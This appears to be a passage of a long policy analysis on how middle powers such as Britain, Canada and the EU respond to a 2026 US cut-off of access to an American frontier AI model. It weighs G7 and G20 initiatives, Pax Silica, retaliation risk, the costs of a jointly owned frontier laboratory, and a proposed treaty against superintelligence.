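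AI executives also offered the G7 common industry standards. Brookings recommended accepting the offer but making the standards enforceable. Industry standards usually settle technical matters, such as how AI agents exchange messages. Brookings wanted these standards to also cover how companies behave, including how they use their control over models and computing power. Such a standard might stop a company from cutting off a customer unfairly, but it wouldn't have helped in June, when the instruction came from a government.

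AI policy specialists spoke less cautiously in Ottawa that week, at a meeting in the British High Commission held under a rule that kept speakers anonymous. One adviser said that if Carney called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen", and that middle powers would have to build a coalition before anyone took such a call seriously. Another participant reported that staff at leading American developers wanted middle powers to step forward because they did not trust their own government to act in good faith. This account is second-hand and anonymous, so it shows at most that some staff would welcome outside pressure.

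### From Davos to Manchester

In a January speech at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Carney had called for middle powers to work together. By June, one of the advisers in Ottawa complained that little had come of it. Canada and Britain both announced investments in AI sovereignty in April, but their plans were separate, according to Global Government Forum's *Governments of UK and Canada announce plans to secure AI sovereignty* (2026). Canada followed with a national AI strategy in June.

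On 28 April, Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, proposed that middle powers invest together in parts of the AI industry where they already have an edge, and combine their work on AI security (Kendall, *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, 2026). She named France, Germany and Canada as partners, and said that the British tests of Mythos had made many other countries interested in working with the institute (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026).

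Most of the money in the speech was for Britain alone: £500 million for British AI companies and £100 million for research on computing hardware. The only money for joint work was £6 million for an existing quantum technology project with Germany. Kendall's one dated promise on international work was that the testing network would publish guidance in July, which it did.

Andy Burnham, who became prime minister that summer, chose a bigger stage. Britain presides over the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, in 2027. Burnham said in September that he would use the presidency to seek a global agreement on AI, with Britain as an "honest broker" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). On 30 November he gave the proposed agreement a name, the Manchester Compact, and listed four principles, which the Prime Minister's Office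 set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

- People can control AI, notice when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham told a committee of MPs that the independent experts might work inside the developers' laboratories, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. That would go well beyond what developers must allow in most countries. He also offered other governments the expertise of the AI Security Institute, which was due to publish proposed standards before the G20 met in Miami in December.

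| Initiative, 2026 | Money | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Carney's Davos speech, January | None | None |
| Kendall's offer, April | £600m, for British companies and research | Publish testing guidance in July (done) |
| G7 summit, June | None reported | Officials to study economic effects; access scheme only discussed |
| Anthropic's promises to Washington, June | Staff and computing power, amounts not given | Early access to models, notice of serious bypasses |
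| Manchester Compact, November | £500m in the British budget for testing, cyber defence and public services | None unless states agree on a text |

The most specific duties in the table are between an American company and the American government, and even those are voluntary. Britain's spending on testing could benefit other countries if its institute shares the results. These initiatives have not yet led any middle power to promise another a share of a budget or a guaranteed place in a testing programme.

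### Can the G20 do it?

A G20 agreement would include both countries with frontier developers, but the group works by consensus, so either country can block a text. Burnham's allies compare his plan with the 2009 summit, when Gordon Brown chaired the group and won support for tougher financial regulation. The American government wanted that summit to succeed, but in 2026 the White House opposes global governance of AI, according to EconoTimes' *UK Plans to Center AI in 2027 G20 Presidency* (2026). The American government also boycotted the G20's 2025 summit in South Africa.

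Proposals for getting round this differ mainly in where Britain should start. *Britain's chairing of the G20 should start with the Commonwealth* (Rogers, 2026) proposes beginning with a group that includes neither the United States nor China. *The UK Should Be the G20's Bridge Builder*, from the South African institute SAIIA, argues that Britain should connect rich economies with the Global South. In August, Chatham House suggested that Britain could win middle powers' support for compatible definitions and incident reports, partly because Britain can talk to both Washington and Beijing. By December, in *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), it was emphasising that guardrails against loss of control would need the support of both governments.

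These proposals could be compatible. Middle powers could prepare standards in a smaller group, then take them to the G20, where the United States would judge a finished text instead of an open-ended plan. But they have little time. Pagoulatos (2026), summarising Politico's reporting for the Greek site Enikos, mentions tight deadlines, disagreements inside the British government and American reservations. Burnham has an advantage that earlier conveners lacked, because leading developers had told him privately that they were worried about the speed of progress and that governments needed to intervene.

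### Pax Silica

While middle powers were discussing a coalition of their own, many of them joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure the supplies that AI depends on, from minerals and chips to data centres and models. It had 24 signatories by September, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and the EU. The EU joined in late June, about two weeks after Europeans lost access to Fable 5. France had initially opposed joining, according to Brookings.

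There were good reasons for this apparent contradiction. Pax Silica already existed, and it gives members some protection if China restricts minerals or other supplies, as well as a way to cooperate on chips and energy. Brookings estimates that a serious middle-power effort in industrial AI, meaning AI for factories, transport and other physical systems, would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national funds could provide tens of billions. A government that can either sign now or wait for an expensive joint programme that may never start will usually sign. Brookings describes alignment with Washington as the default for states that have not built their own framework.

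The June order may even have made joining more attractive. A government that learns how easily it can lose American technology has a reason to build alternatives, but those take years, and until then it has a reason to stay on good terms with the United States. It is doubtful that membership helps, however, because the order made no exception for citizens of Japan and South Korea, which had joined before the EU did.

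Joining Pax Silica may also limit which other groups a country can join. In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries that had signed another American text, the AI Opportunity Statement. According to the draft, countries that sign the Pax Silica declaration make a commitment that they can't combine with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was probably China's World AI Cooperation Organization, but the draft does not name China, and its wording could also cover a group formed by Britain, Canada and France. The letter is undated, and Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it. If Washington enforces such a rule, countries that joined Pax Silica because they had no coalition of their own would find it harder to form one later.

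Brookings recommends working inside Pax Silica on shared interests, such as resilience against Chinese pressure, and outside it on models, data, cloud services and public purchasing. This is sensible as long as the US government tolerates it.

### Dependence on American models and chips

The cut-off seems to have done limited immediate damage. A ministry that lost Fable 5 on 12 June could switch that night to one of Anthropic's older models, or to another company's. An order covering every American model or the large cloud services would be far more serious, since few governments could move their data and software quickly.

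How much a country loses from a cut-off depends on what it uses the models for. Winter-Levy and colleagues call the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives the "frontier premium". The premium may be small for drafting letters and large for finding unknown software flaws, a task at which Anthropic said Mythos 5 was better than any other model. A cut-off may therefore do the most harm to countries trying to defend their networks, the purpose for which foreign governments originally wanted Mythos.

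They also describe four possible futures, based on whether progress is fast or slow and whether the premium is large or small. In "Chokepoint World", progress is fast and the gap keeps widening. The United States would then have both the means and a motive to keep the best systems to itself, and other countries would need leverage over the supply chain to keep their access. They consider such leverage useful in almost every future. But only a few middle powers make something as hard to replace as Dutch lithography machines, so this advice helps the Netherlands much more than Portugal or Kenya.

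Cheaper preparations are open to more countries. Brookings suggests software that can move between suppliers, joint reserves of advanced chips, and open-weight models as a fallback. A hospital that had already tested its software on an open-weight model could keep that software running through an outage, though it would work less well. In February, four months before the cut-off, ECFR's *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026) proposed that the G7 protect its members' continued access to critical AI systems. But the G7 includes the United States, so any guarantee from the group would depend on the government most likely to break it. The paper also proposed a shared computing cluster for public-interest research, which could later lead to jointly built frontier models.

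### Fear of retaliation

A coalition that tries to reduce this dependence could provoke the United States while its members are still dependent. According to Brookings, Washington might respond with licence conditions on advanced chips, stricter terms in cloud contracts, pressure through security alliances, or tariffs on semiconductors under a national security trade law. Rogers observes that the Trump administration prefers deals that run through Washington and uses measures such as tariffs when others refuse its demands.

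Politicians clearly have this in mind. After making her offer to middle powers, Kendall said it did not weaken Britain's "deep, close and enduring relationship" with the United States, and she recommitted the government to a technology deal with Washington. Britain could hardly have threatened to leave that deal in June without putting its own access at greater risk.

None of the initiatives described here has yet drawn the retaliation Brookings lists, so governments may be overestimating the danger, though perhaps none has threatened American interests enough to provoke it. The United States also needs European, Japanese and South Korean equipment, and punishing those suppliers would hurt American chip buyers. But a country that relies on American troops has more to lose than Switzerland does. Brookings recommends that a coalition prepare with shared reserves and a wider range of suppliers.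 Unless members also promise to share the losses from retaliation, the most exposed countries have good reason to stay out.

### The temptation of a separate deal

A country can also try to protect itself by moving closer to one of the superpowers. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) lists this as one of four reasonable strategies, along with specialising in one part of the supply chain, sharing sovereignty with other countries, and using technology from several suppliers. The country might offer public data, energy or preferential treatment in exchange for models and data centres. In the United Arab Emirates, for example, OpenAI's offer included nationwide access to its chatbot.

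Chatham House acknowledged that alignment has merit, because no middle power is likely to build the next Mythos. But it warned on 3 June that picking a side does not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis. The order nine days later supported this warning, because it treated citizens of the closest American allies like everyone else. Access came back within three weeks, before any coalition could have achieved anything, which could be an argument for alignment. But the restoration followed negotiations between Anthropic and the US government, and there is little evidence that allied governments brought it about.

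Separate deals can stop a coalition from forming even when every country would prefer the coalition. Suppose five countries seek guaranteed access worth $100 million to each, which they will get only if all five stay in the coalition. Washington offers each a private deal worth $60 million. A country that refuses gets nothing if the coalition collapses. If it thinks each of the other four is 90% likely to stay, and that they decide independently, the chance that all four stay is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Refusing is then worth about $66 million on average, slightly more than the private deal. If its confidence in each partner falls to 85%, refusing is worth only about $52 million, and it should take the deal.

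| Countries needed | Confidence in each partner | Chance of success if this country stays | Average value of staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 5 | 90% | 66% | $66m |
| All 5 | 85% | 52% | $52m |
| All 10 of 10 | 90% | 39% | $39m |
| Any 4 of 5 | 90% | 95% | $95m |

Here a country leaves because it expects the others to fail, unlike a free-rider, which stays out because it expects them to succeed without it. A small loss of trust can therefore break up the group, and requiring more countries makes it more fragile. A coalition that can go ahead after losing one member is much sturdier. In a related proposal, Brookings suggests supermajority votes instead of vetoes, and access to shared resources in proportion to what each member contributes.

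The "trusted partners" scheme discussed at Évian could work like the private offers in this example if Washington chose the partners one at a time. Britain would be an obvious candidate. Its institute already has agreements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, so Britain has more to offer a coalition than most countries. It also has more to lose by upsetting Washington or the companies.

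### Safety, access or industry

The June order raised the awkward question of whether any coalition's members would have supported it. Safety campaigners had long wanted a government to be able to stop a frontier release, and Albergotti remarked that the White House had now imposed something like the pause they had asked for. Many allies, however, mostly wanted the models back. Von der Leyen expressed both views, asking for access to the best models and praising the American government for supervising them.

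British policy has moved between these aims too. Kendall described calls to pause AI as a "double betrayal" of British talent and interests, and her funding went mainly to industry. Seven months later, Burnham warned of systems that could improve themselves without human direction and wanted human control at the top of the G20's agenda. In between, Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) urged the government to pool technology for public services with the dozens of countries that have similar needs. Each aim calls for different partners. Japan and South Korea are obvious choices for industry and robotics, Canada for safety research, and almost any country for public services. A serious agreement on loss of control needs the United States and China.

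A coalition could begin by demanding that, if the United States suspends a model again, it show its evidence to allied countries' testing institutes and treat approved defenders in those countries the same as American ones. This would serve both safety and access, because more testers would examine the alleged weakness and a hospital in Canada would not have to wait longer for access than one in Ohio. American officials could refuse, particularly if their evidence was secret, but they would find this much easier to accept than foreign limits on American developers. Britain already has an institute that could do the testing.

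The demand would do little for governments that mainly want contracts for their own companies, and they may prefer to deal with Washington on their own. France and Canada would also have to consider whether British priorities might change again before a joint programme produced results.

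## The proposal for a jointly owned frontier laboratory

Middle powers could protect themselves against another cut-off like the one in June 2026 by owning a frontier developer together. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues proposed this in November 2025 in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, arguing that a group of mid-sized economies could train models close to the best American ones by pooling compute, researchers and data. Ten countries could probably afford the first large machine. Staying at the frontier would cost far more, and the laboratory would have to compete with free open-weight models that are about three months behind the frontier.

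### Dependency or weakness

Abecassis and colleagues use the term "AI bridge powers" for countries that have engineers, data and some compute but lack the scale to sustain frontier development alone. These are roughly the middle powers. The memo's 29 signatories include Yoshua Bengio and a former chief scientific adviser to the Indian government.

They think each of these countries faces a choice between two kinds of vulnerability. If it adopts American or Chinese models, it depends on suppliers who could copy sensitive data, worsen the terms of trade, withhold the best features or end the service. If it limits its use of AI to avoid this, it becomes weak, because countries with frontier models pull ahead in industry, science and war. The danger is greatest in public services, because citizens can't switch to a different tax office the way a company can change supplier when a contract goes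 bad.

The memo compares four ways of getting frontier AI, in a table adapted from an earlier proposal, Public AI's *An Airbus for AI* (2025).

| Strategy | Close to the frontier? | Control | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy access to closed models | Yes, but several months behind | Supplier can restrict or end access | Low at first |
| Use open-weight models | More than six months behind | Some foreign dependence remains | Low |
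| Support national companies | Behind, because efforts are scattered | Partial; may need foreign owners | High for each country |
| Build models jointly | Achievable | Strongest | Shared |

Abecassis and colleagues conclude that only the fourth strategy is viable. But they judge the first three by their record and the fourth by what it might achieve, so the comparison is uneven. A country can also combine strategies, for example by buying American models for everyday work and keeping an open-weight model ready in case the supplier cuts off access. The six-month figure for open-weight models also conflicts with another passage in the memo, where they write that some of these models nearly match closed models in certain abilities, with a lag of only three months.

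### Compute, researchers and data

The case for sharing is that training an AI model costs the same however many people use it, while the cost of running it grows with use. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a shorter article about the memo, compares training a model to writing a book and using it to printing copies. Ten countries could therefore split the cost of training one model, and each could pay to run it for its own hospitals and ministries.

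Abecassis and colleagues point to computing capacity that Europe has already built or planned. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 graphics processors, and they expected five AI gigafactories to deliver more than 100,000 specialised chips each by 2027. That date now looks optimistic, because the EU opened its tender for the gigafactories only in July 2026. The partners could link data centres in several countries for some of the training, though Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that concentrated compute still performs somewhat better.

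The plan also depends on American chips. According to a note at the end of the memo, it assumes continued access to advanced hardware, much of which American companies sell. The partners would therefore replace some of their dependence on American models with dependence on American chips. That is probably a better position, because a chip in a German data centre keeps working after a new export ban, whereas access to a model on its developer's servers can end the same day. But the laboratory would need new chips every year or two, and the US government could block the sale.

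Of the 100 most-cited researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Abecassis and colleagues suggest that the partners could "call home" many of them with high salaries and a worthwhile mission. The figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because it comes from Google Scholar profiles tagged "machine learning" and includes anyone born outside the two countries, even those who have spent their careers in California. Citation counts also reflect influential papers, some of them decades old, while a frontier developer needs people who have recently trained very large models.

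Pooling data would help least. Most of the text that developers train on is already public, so members would save mainly by sharing the cost of expert work, such as doctors writing and marking medical answers. Members could also add government records or persuade their companies to license private data.

### Who would be in charge

Abecassis and colleagues propose principles for running the laboratory rather than a constitution. They want a few core sites, fewer than the number of member states, so that researchers can work close together. Governments would oversee an appointed leadership that could make day-to-day decisions without waiting for everyone to agree. Founding members could contribute money, computing power, data or staff, and other countries could join as research partners with fewer rights.

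The proposal leaves the hardest choices to the founders. The partnership might license its models, run them centrally for members or publish them for anyone to download. This choice would determine who has a reason to pay, because a country that stays out gets nothing from a licensed model but can use a published one for free. The founders would also have to decide whether to give every member the same licence or give more to those who contribute more.

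The memo names no members and sets no budget, voting rules or timetable. It also doesn't say what happens when a member leaves, or who could stop the release of a dangerous model. Diplomats could spend a year or more on any of these questions. On timing, the memo says only that pooled compute could probably produce frontier models "in the next few years", and that governments need to move quickly because latecomers will face higher barriers. Most of the precedents that Abecassis and colleagues cite moved slowly, and they admit that the partners would have to adapt them significantly to work at the speed of AI.

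### Counting the chips

The memo's chart of computing power shows 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the G7 without the United States. By these figures, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom together have about a fourteenth of the American total.

These counts are far too low. They come from a database of large computing clusters that researchers compiled from news articles and public lists, according to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation*. The database covered an estimated 10–20% of the world's capacity in early 2025. The chart's three groups total 1.39 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's separate count of chip sales had passed 15 million by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), so the chart shows only about 9% of the total.

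If the database misses the same share everywhere, the six countries have about 850,000 H100-equivalents instead of the 79,000 it lists. The ratio between countries is more reliable than the counts. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which introduced the database, describes the distribution as broadly representative despite the gaps.

Even the corrected figure does not show how much computing power the partnership could use. American cloud companies own some of the chips, and other customers are already using most of the rest. Some likely partners, such as South Korea and the Netherlands, are not in the G7, so the chart leaves out their chips.

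### What ten members would pay

Abecassis and colleagues project that the hardware for the world's leading cluster will cost $20.6 billion in 2028. They start from $3 billion in 2025, the estimated cost of the cluster that trained xAI's Grok 3, and multiply by 1.9 a year, the average growth since 2019. They use a similar calculation to project that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028. This includes a share of the hardware, so adding the two figures would count some of the cost twice.

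The 2028 cluster would cost each of ten members about $2.1 billion if they split it equally. The memo notes that this is the price of building one cluster, not an annual budget. A laboratory also has to pay its researchers and replace its machines to keep up with the frontier.

If the partners build a leading cluster in 2028 and another in 2030, the second would cost $74.3 billion at the same growth rate. The table's figure for staff is $65 billion over four years, an estimate by Anton Leicht, the critic of middle-power regulation.

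| Cost, 2028–2031 | Total | Each of ten members |
|---|---|---|
| Leading cluster, 2028 | $20.6bn | $2.1bn |
| Replacement cluster, 2030 | $74.3bn | $7.4bn |
| Research staff, four years | $65bn | $6.5bn |
| Total | $159.9bn | $16bn, or $4bn a year |

The four-year cost is almost eight times the price of the first cluster, and it excludes electricity, buildings, data and serving users. Each member would owe $4 billion a year. For comparison, the EU's whole gigafactory tender offers up to €10 billion of public money.

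The starting point may also be too low. Epoch AI, whose data the memo uses, found that hardware costs for the leading machines doubled every year, and calculated that the largest one in 2030 would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. If that machine cost $200 billion and costs doubled every year until then, the largest one in 2028 would cost about $50 billion. The memo's notes include forecasts for a leading cluster in 2028 that range from $10 billion to hundreds of billions, and a caution about all the projections.

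American spending has also grown since the memo appeared. Abecassis and colleagues cited more than $300 billion for American technology companies in 2025, and five of those companies will probably spend over $700 billion in 2026. At that rate, they would spend $20.6 billion in eleven days. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since much of this money buys computing power to serve billions of users, which the partnership wouldn't need at first. A better comparison is the $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, that Anthropic pays to rent a single cluster owned by xAI, according to *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026).

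### The $500 billion version

Leicht wrote that essay just after the June order to work out what a serious attempt would take. He estimated that it would cost about $500 billion over four years.

| Item | Cost, in billions |
|---|---|
| Chips and secure data centres | $275–300 |
| Public support, such as energy subsidies and payments to host regions | $80 |
| Staff | $65 |
| Existing AI companies and their teams | $25 |
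| Rented and repurposed compute until the data centres open | $25 |
| Energy and grid improvements | $13 |
| Access to foreign AI agents | $3 |
| Total | $486–511 |

Compute accounts for most of the difference from the smaller estimate. Leicht thinks the project needs about as much compute as one major American developer has scheduled, or roughly three million Nvidia Blackwell chips. Five gigafactories with 100,000 chips each would provide a sixth of that.

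He says his figures could be far off, and some look too high. He allows $10 billion for about 150 senior researchers at $5–8 million a year each, but over four years that comes to less than $5 billion. Correcting this would hardly change the total, while an error in the price of chips would matter much more.

Abecassis and colleagues want the partnership to rely on new methods to make up for having less money. They cite the French developer Mistral and China's DeepSeek, which came fairly close to the frontier while spending less. Leicht replies that the low cost figures quoted for Chinese models cover only the final training run. A developer also needs compute for experiments, for the later stages of training and for the AI agents that now do much of its programming. He thinks new methods are unlikely to work, and expects that if a successful one exists, a rich developer with more chips will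 probably find it first.

His project would resemble a private company, run by exceptional researchers and owned mainly by governments. Each government would appoint a senior "czar" to deal with the company, so that officials could raise concerns without running the research. The EU, Canada and Australia would form the core. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they depend for their security on the United States, which could offer each a better private deal. Members would commit most of their funding and infrastructure in advance, and any that left early would lose their investment.

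The company would recruit heavily from American developers, partly because their staff know unpublished techniques. Leicht expects a first model within months of the first data centres opening. It would be a few months behind the frontier, which Leicht thinks the project might reach within two years of its launch.

The plan depends on Nvidia being allowed to sell the chips. If the US government blocked the sale, the coalition would withhold things American companies need, such as Dutch lithography machines. Leicht hopes that Nvidia, which would lose both customers and supplies, would then lobby for the project. He calls this a highly risky bet, because the members would use their best bargaining tool to protect one laboratory. The United States could also retaliate through trade or defence, where it has more leverage than the members do.

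It is unclear how strongly Leicht favours trying this. He wrote that some readers would see a plan and others would see a demonstration that it could never work. Four months earlier, in *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) had argued that middle powers could compete by adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht still prefers access deals with the United States, but thinks they would fail if American policy became erratic enough and frontier models important enough. An interview by Reed presents the joint laboratory more simply as something Leicht thinks middle powers should build.

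He argues more firmly against a laboratory that trails the frontier. In his view, it couldn't replace the best American models if the United States withheld them, and countries would do better to buy those models if the United States kept selling them. Abecassis and colleagues disagree, arguing that even a partnership that never reached the frontier would bring researchers home, improve data and give members better computing infrastructure. Those benefits are real, but governments could get most of them more cheaply by funding them directly. The memo concedes that only competitive models would reduce the dangers of dependency and weakness, which are its main reasons for the project.

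### What earlier joint projects shared

Governments and companies have pooled expensive technology before, but they have shared very different things.

| Project | What the partners pool | Who controls the result |
|---|---|---|
| CERN | Money for particle accelerators | Member states run the laboratory; scientists publish the findings |
| Airbus | Engineers, factories and public support | A listed company in which France, Germany and Spain keep minority stakes |
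| EuroHPC | Money for supercomputers | Users run their own projects on shared machines |
| Apertus | Swiss university researchers and a public supercomputer | Anyone can download the model and inspect how it was made |
| Cohere and Aleph Alpha | Two companies' staff, technology and customers | Private shareholders |

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is the usual model for a joint AI laboratory. Abecassis and colleagues admire its funding system, in which richer members pay more. But physicists want to publish what CERN finds, and no member is harmed much if other countries read the results. The parameters of a frontier model would be valuable to competitors and dangerous if misused, so an AI laboratory would need secrecy that CERN was not designed to provide.

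Airbus is a closer comparison, because its partners wanted to sell a product against a dominant American rival. French and German leaders backed it in the 1960s, and British and Spanish leaders joined later. Public AI uses it as the model for an international public-private laboratory with open infrastructure. Airbus eventually became the world's largest aircraft maker, which is a reason for optimism. But an aircraft design can sell for decades, giving its maker time to recover the cost, while Leicht expects a new frontier model to keep its lead for about three months. Airbus also had natural customers in national airlines, whereas he thinks the AI project might need protectionist measures to persuade companies to use its models.

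The European High-Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) already runs supercomputers for its members. In October 2026 the European Commission's president confirmed that Canada was joining, according to TechSpot's *Europe and Canada team up in AI computing alliance* (2026). This pools equipment across the Atlantic, but the members do not share a model. To use those machines for a frontier laboratory, governments would have to take them away from climate scientists, medical researchers and other users. Leicht proposes doing this until the new data centres open.

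Apertus, a language model that Swiss public institutions released in 2025, is an example of what a small country can build with a public supercomputer. It was not close to the frontier and was not intended to be. Its developers published the training data and methods as well as the parameters, so outsiders can study it far more thoroughly than most open-weight models. A university or ministry might value that openness more than slightly higher benchmark scores.

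The Canadian developer Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha formed their alliance in April 2026. Schwarz Group, a major shareholder in Aleph Alpha, committed $600 million (Goldman, 2026, *Cohere’s European push highlights the rise of AI’s middle powers*), which is about 3% of the projected price of the 2028 cluster. The deal was made without a treaty, and it may produce useful business software. But it gives neither the Canadian nor the German government a guaranteed right to the models, and the shareholders could later sell to an American company.

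The project closest to the Blueprint is the European Future AI Lab, which European countries have agreed to set up with private partners. It has initial funding of over €1 billion and should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. Governments have thus accepted the idea of a joint laboratory for frontier models within about a year of the memo. The initial funding could pay for good research on reliability or new methods, but not for a leading cluster, since it would cover roughly one month of Anthropic's rent to xAI. Leicht had already warned that European institutions tend to scale back ambitious plans until they no longer serve their purpose.

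### Models anyone can download

A joint laboratory would have to improve on open-weight models that are already free. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far these models trail closed ones. It takes an open-weight model's score on a combined index of benchmarks and finds the first date when a publicly available closed model scored as high. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

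The lag depends partly on the day it is measured. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its developer published the parameters on 4 November, and it has fallen another day behind each day since. The large open-weight models that Raschka lists from 2024 onwards were 64 to 175 days behind at release. Epoch AI, using a different index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

The true gap may be larger. Developers keep some models private, so a company may have reached a given score months before the public could use the model. Open-weight models also tend to do better on tests whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison using 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4–6 months on those tests and 8–10 months on tests with private questions. Some developers may have trained their models, deliberately or not, on the public questions.

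Even so, these results weaken the case for a joint laboratory. If the partners spent $160 billion and were still six months behind the frontier, any member could probably have downloaded a better model for free. To be worth the money, the laboratory would have to get closer to the frontier than Kimi, offer something Kimi lacks, or serve as a backup in case developers stop releasing free models.

The best of these reasons is insurance against losing access to new open-weight models. Abecassis and colleagues expect national security agencies to press developers to stop releasing them once they become dangerous enough. A hospital could keep using a model it had already downloaded, but that model would fall further behind newer ones each month. The best open-weight models currently come from China, so a middle power that relies on them depends on decisions by Chinese companies and their government.

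Licences are a smaller problem. The memo notes that Meta prohibits most military uses of its Llama models, which matters mainly to defence ministries. Goldman reports concerns that Chinese models favour the Chinese government's views on history, politics and medicine. A country with enough skilled engineers can test for such bias and retrain an open-weight model to reduce it, but it has much less freedom to do this with a closed model. Chatham House therefore considers foreign open models significantly better for middle powers than foreign closed ones, but warns that they do not end dependence on foreign technology.

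### When a joint laboratory would be worth having

The value of a jointly owned laboratory depends heavily on how AI develops. Winter-Levy and colleagues describe four possible futures, "Chokepoint World", "Tiered Access", "Transform or Die" and "Adopt for Advantage", based on the speed of progress and the gap between the best models and cheap alternatives. The same two variables can be used to test the Blueprint.

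| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow progress** | Little need, because free models are nearly as good and stay useful for longer | Best case: members need better models and have time to catch up |
| **Fast progress** | Free models are enough while developers keep publishing them | Greatest need, but hardest to achieve |

If the models available to a country are only slightly behind the newest ones, it gains more from using AI well than from building it. A ministry that spends its money on training staff and connecting hospital records would get more from a three-month-old model than its neighbour would from a new model that nobody has learned to use.

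The difficult case is Chokepoint World, where progress is fast and the gap is large. Members would most want a model of their own, but the laboratory would be trying to catch up with developers that were pulling further ahead, and the US government would have the same reasons to restrict chips as to restrict models. American developers would use their private models to speed up their research, and *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts that the leader's advantage can only grow once AI does most of that research. Leicht draws the opposite conclusion from similar premises. He thinks a follower without frontier coding agents falls further behind each year, so a country must either build a frontier developer or accept that it will never catch up.

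Progress in 2026 has been fast, but Raschka's estimate suggests that the gap between public models is still small. That favours adoption for now, though not conclusively, because leading developers have stronger unreleased models and a few restrictions could widen the gap quickly. Winter-Levy and colleagues advise governments to preserve their options when the right choice is unclear, but they also note that early bets can bring large returns, as Taiwan's investment in semiconductors did in the 1980s.

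The partners could apply this advice by building in stages. They might first pool engineers, test data and one modest cluster, and commit to a frontier-sized machine only if free models stopped improving or suppliers cut off access again. Leicht would probably object that this would be too late to start. The first stage would at least show whether the members could agree on a site and a director before they spent tens of billions.

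Forethought, a group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, doubts that middle powers could catch up with the United States and does not recommend that they try. It would prefer that they make themselves harder to abandon by hosting data centres in return for guaranteed access, buying shares in American developers, and building up the factories and robots that AI needs to affect the physical world. More drastically, it suggests that they prepare to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China if the United States refuses them access. This would cost less than a laboratory, but it could provoke the break with Washington that they fear.

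### Safety and the race

Abecassis and colleagues expect a joint laboratory to make AI safer. Researchers who dislike the secrecy of private companies might prefer to work there, and other developers might then have to behave more responsibly to keep their staff. The laboratory would not have to satisfy shareholders every quarter, so it could spend more on making models reliable. Its members would also understand frontier systems first-hand, which would help them write rules and judge companies' claims.

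The last of these arguments seems the most convincing. A government that relies on a company's own account of a dangerous model is in a weak position, as several governments found in June. Engineers who have trained a similar model could tell ministers which of the company's claims made sense. But testers can acquire some of that knowledge without building a frontier model, as Britain's institute has done.

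Others worry that another developer would intensify competition. If the United States and China already cut corners on safety because each fears the other, a third group near the frontier would give both another rival. OpenAI and Anthropic both began with promises to develop AI more responsibly than others, and both are now leading competitors. Public ownership would not remove the pressure, because ministers who had spent $160 billion would want results before the next election. Abecassis and colleagues themselves urge speed and mention military benefits.

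Forethought lists arguments on both sides of a related question, whether the world would be better off with stronger middle powers. Such countries could prevent one country's political failure from becoming everyone's, and could press the superpowers to slow reckless development. But a world with more powerful states might be more prone to war and racing, and governments would find it harder to control weapons that favour the attacker, such as engineered pathogens.

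The laboratory's effect on the race would depend on how close it came to the leading developers. If it trailed them by six months, it would give American developers little reason to speed up, but it would also have little influence over them. If it caught up, its example would have more influence, but competition from it would also do more harm. To argue that the laboratory could succeed and gain influence without adding to the race, its supporters would have to show that its members would slow down when their rivals did not.

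The ownership structure could make it harder to withdraw a dangerous model. Abecassis and colleagues consider it an advantage that members with different interests would find it difficult to withhold a model from one another. This would protect a member from being cut off again. But if testers found that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, the same disagreements could delay the decision to withdraw it. Governments would also own a developer they were supposed to regulate, and the EU's AI Office might have to order the recall of a model that European governments had paid for.

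The founders could reduce both problems in the treaty or contract that created the laboratory. They could let an independent testing body stop a training run or a release without a vote of the members, state publicly which test results would trigger a stop, and limit how long it could last without new evidence. Some governments would resist these terms because they would slow the laboratory down. But the founders would agree on them much more easily before the first model exists than after a member's economy depends on it.

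## The proposal for a treaty against superintelligence without the superpowers

Amadori, Alfour, Miotti and Behrens want middle powers to stop the race to build more capable AI rather than take part in it through a joint laboratory. They propose a binding treaty under which middle powers would try to prevent every state, including the United States and China, from building superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Neither superpower would have to join at the start. Members would begin with trade restrictions, add heavier penalties if other states went further, and in an extreme case claim the right to use force.

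The treaty would take effect once its members had 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. Rich middle powers could easily meet the GDP threshold, but they would need India or several other populous countries to meet the population threshold.

### A race with no safe ally

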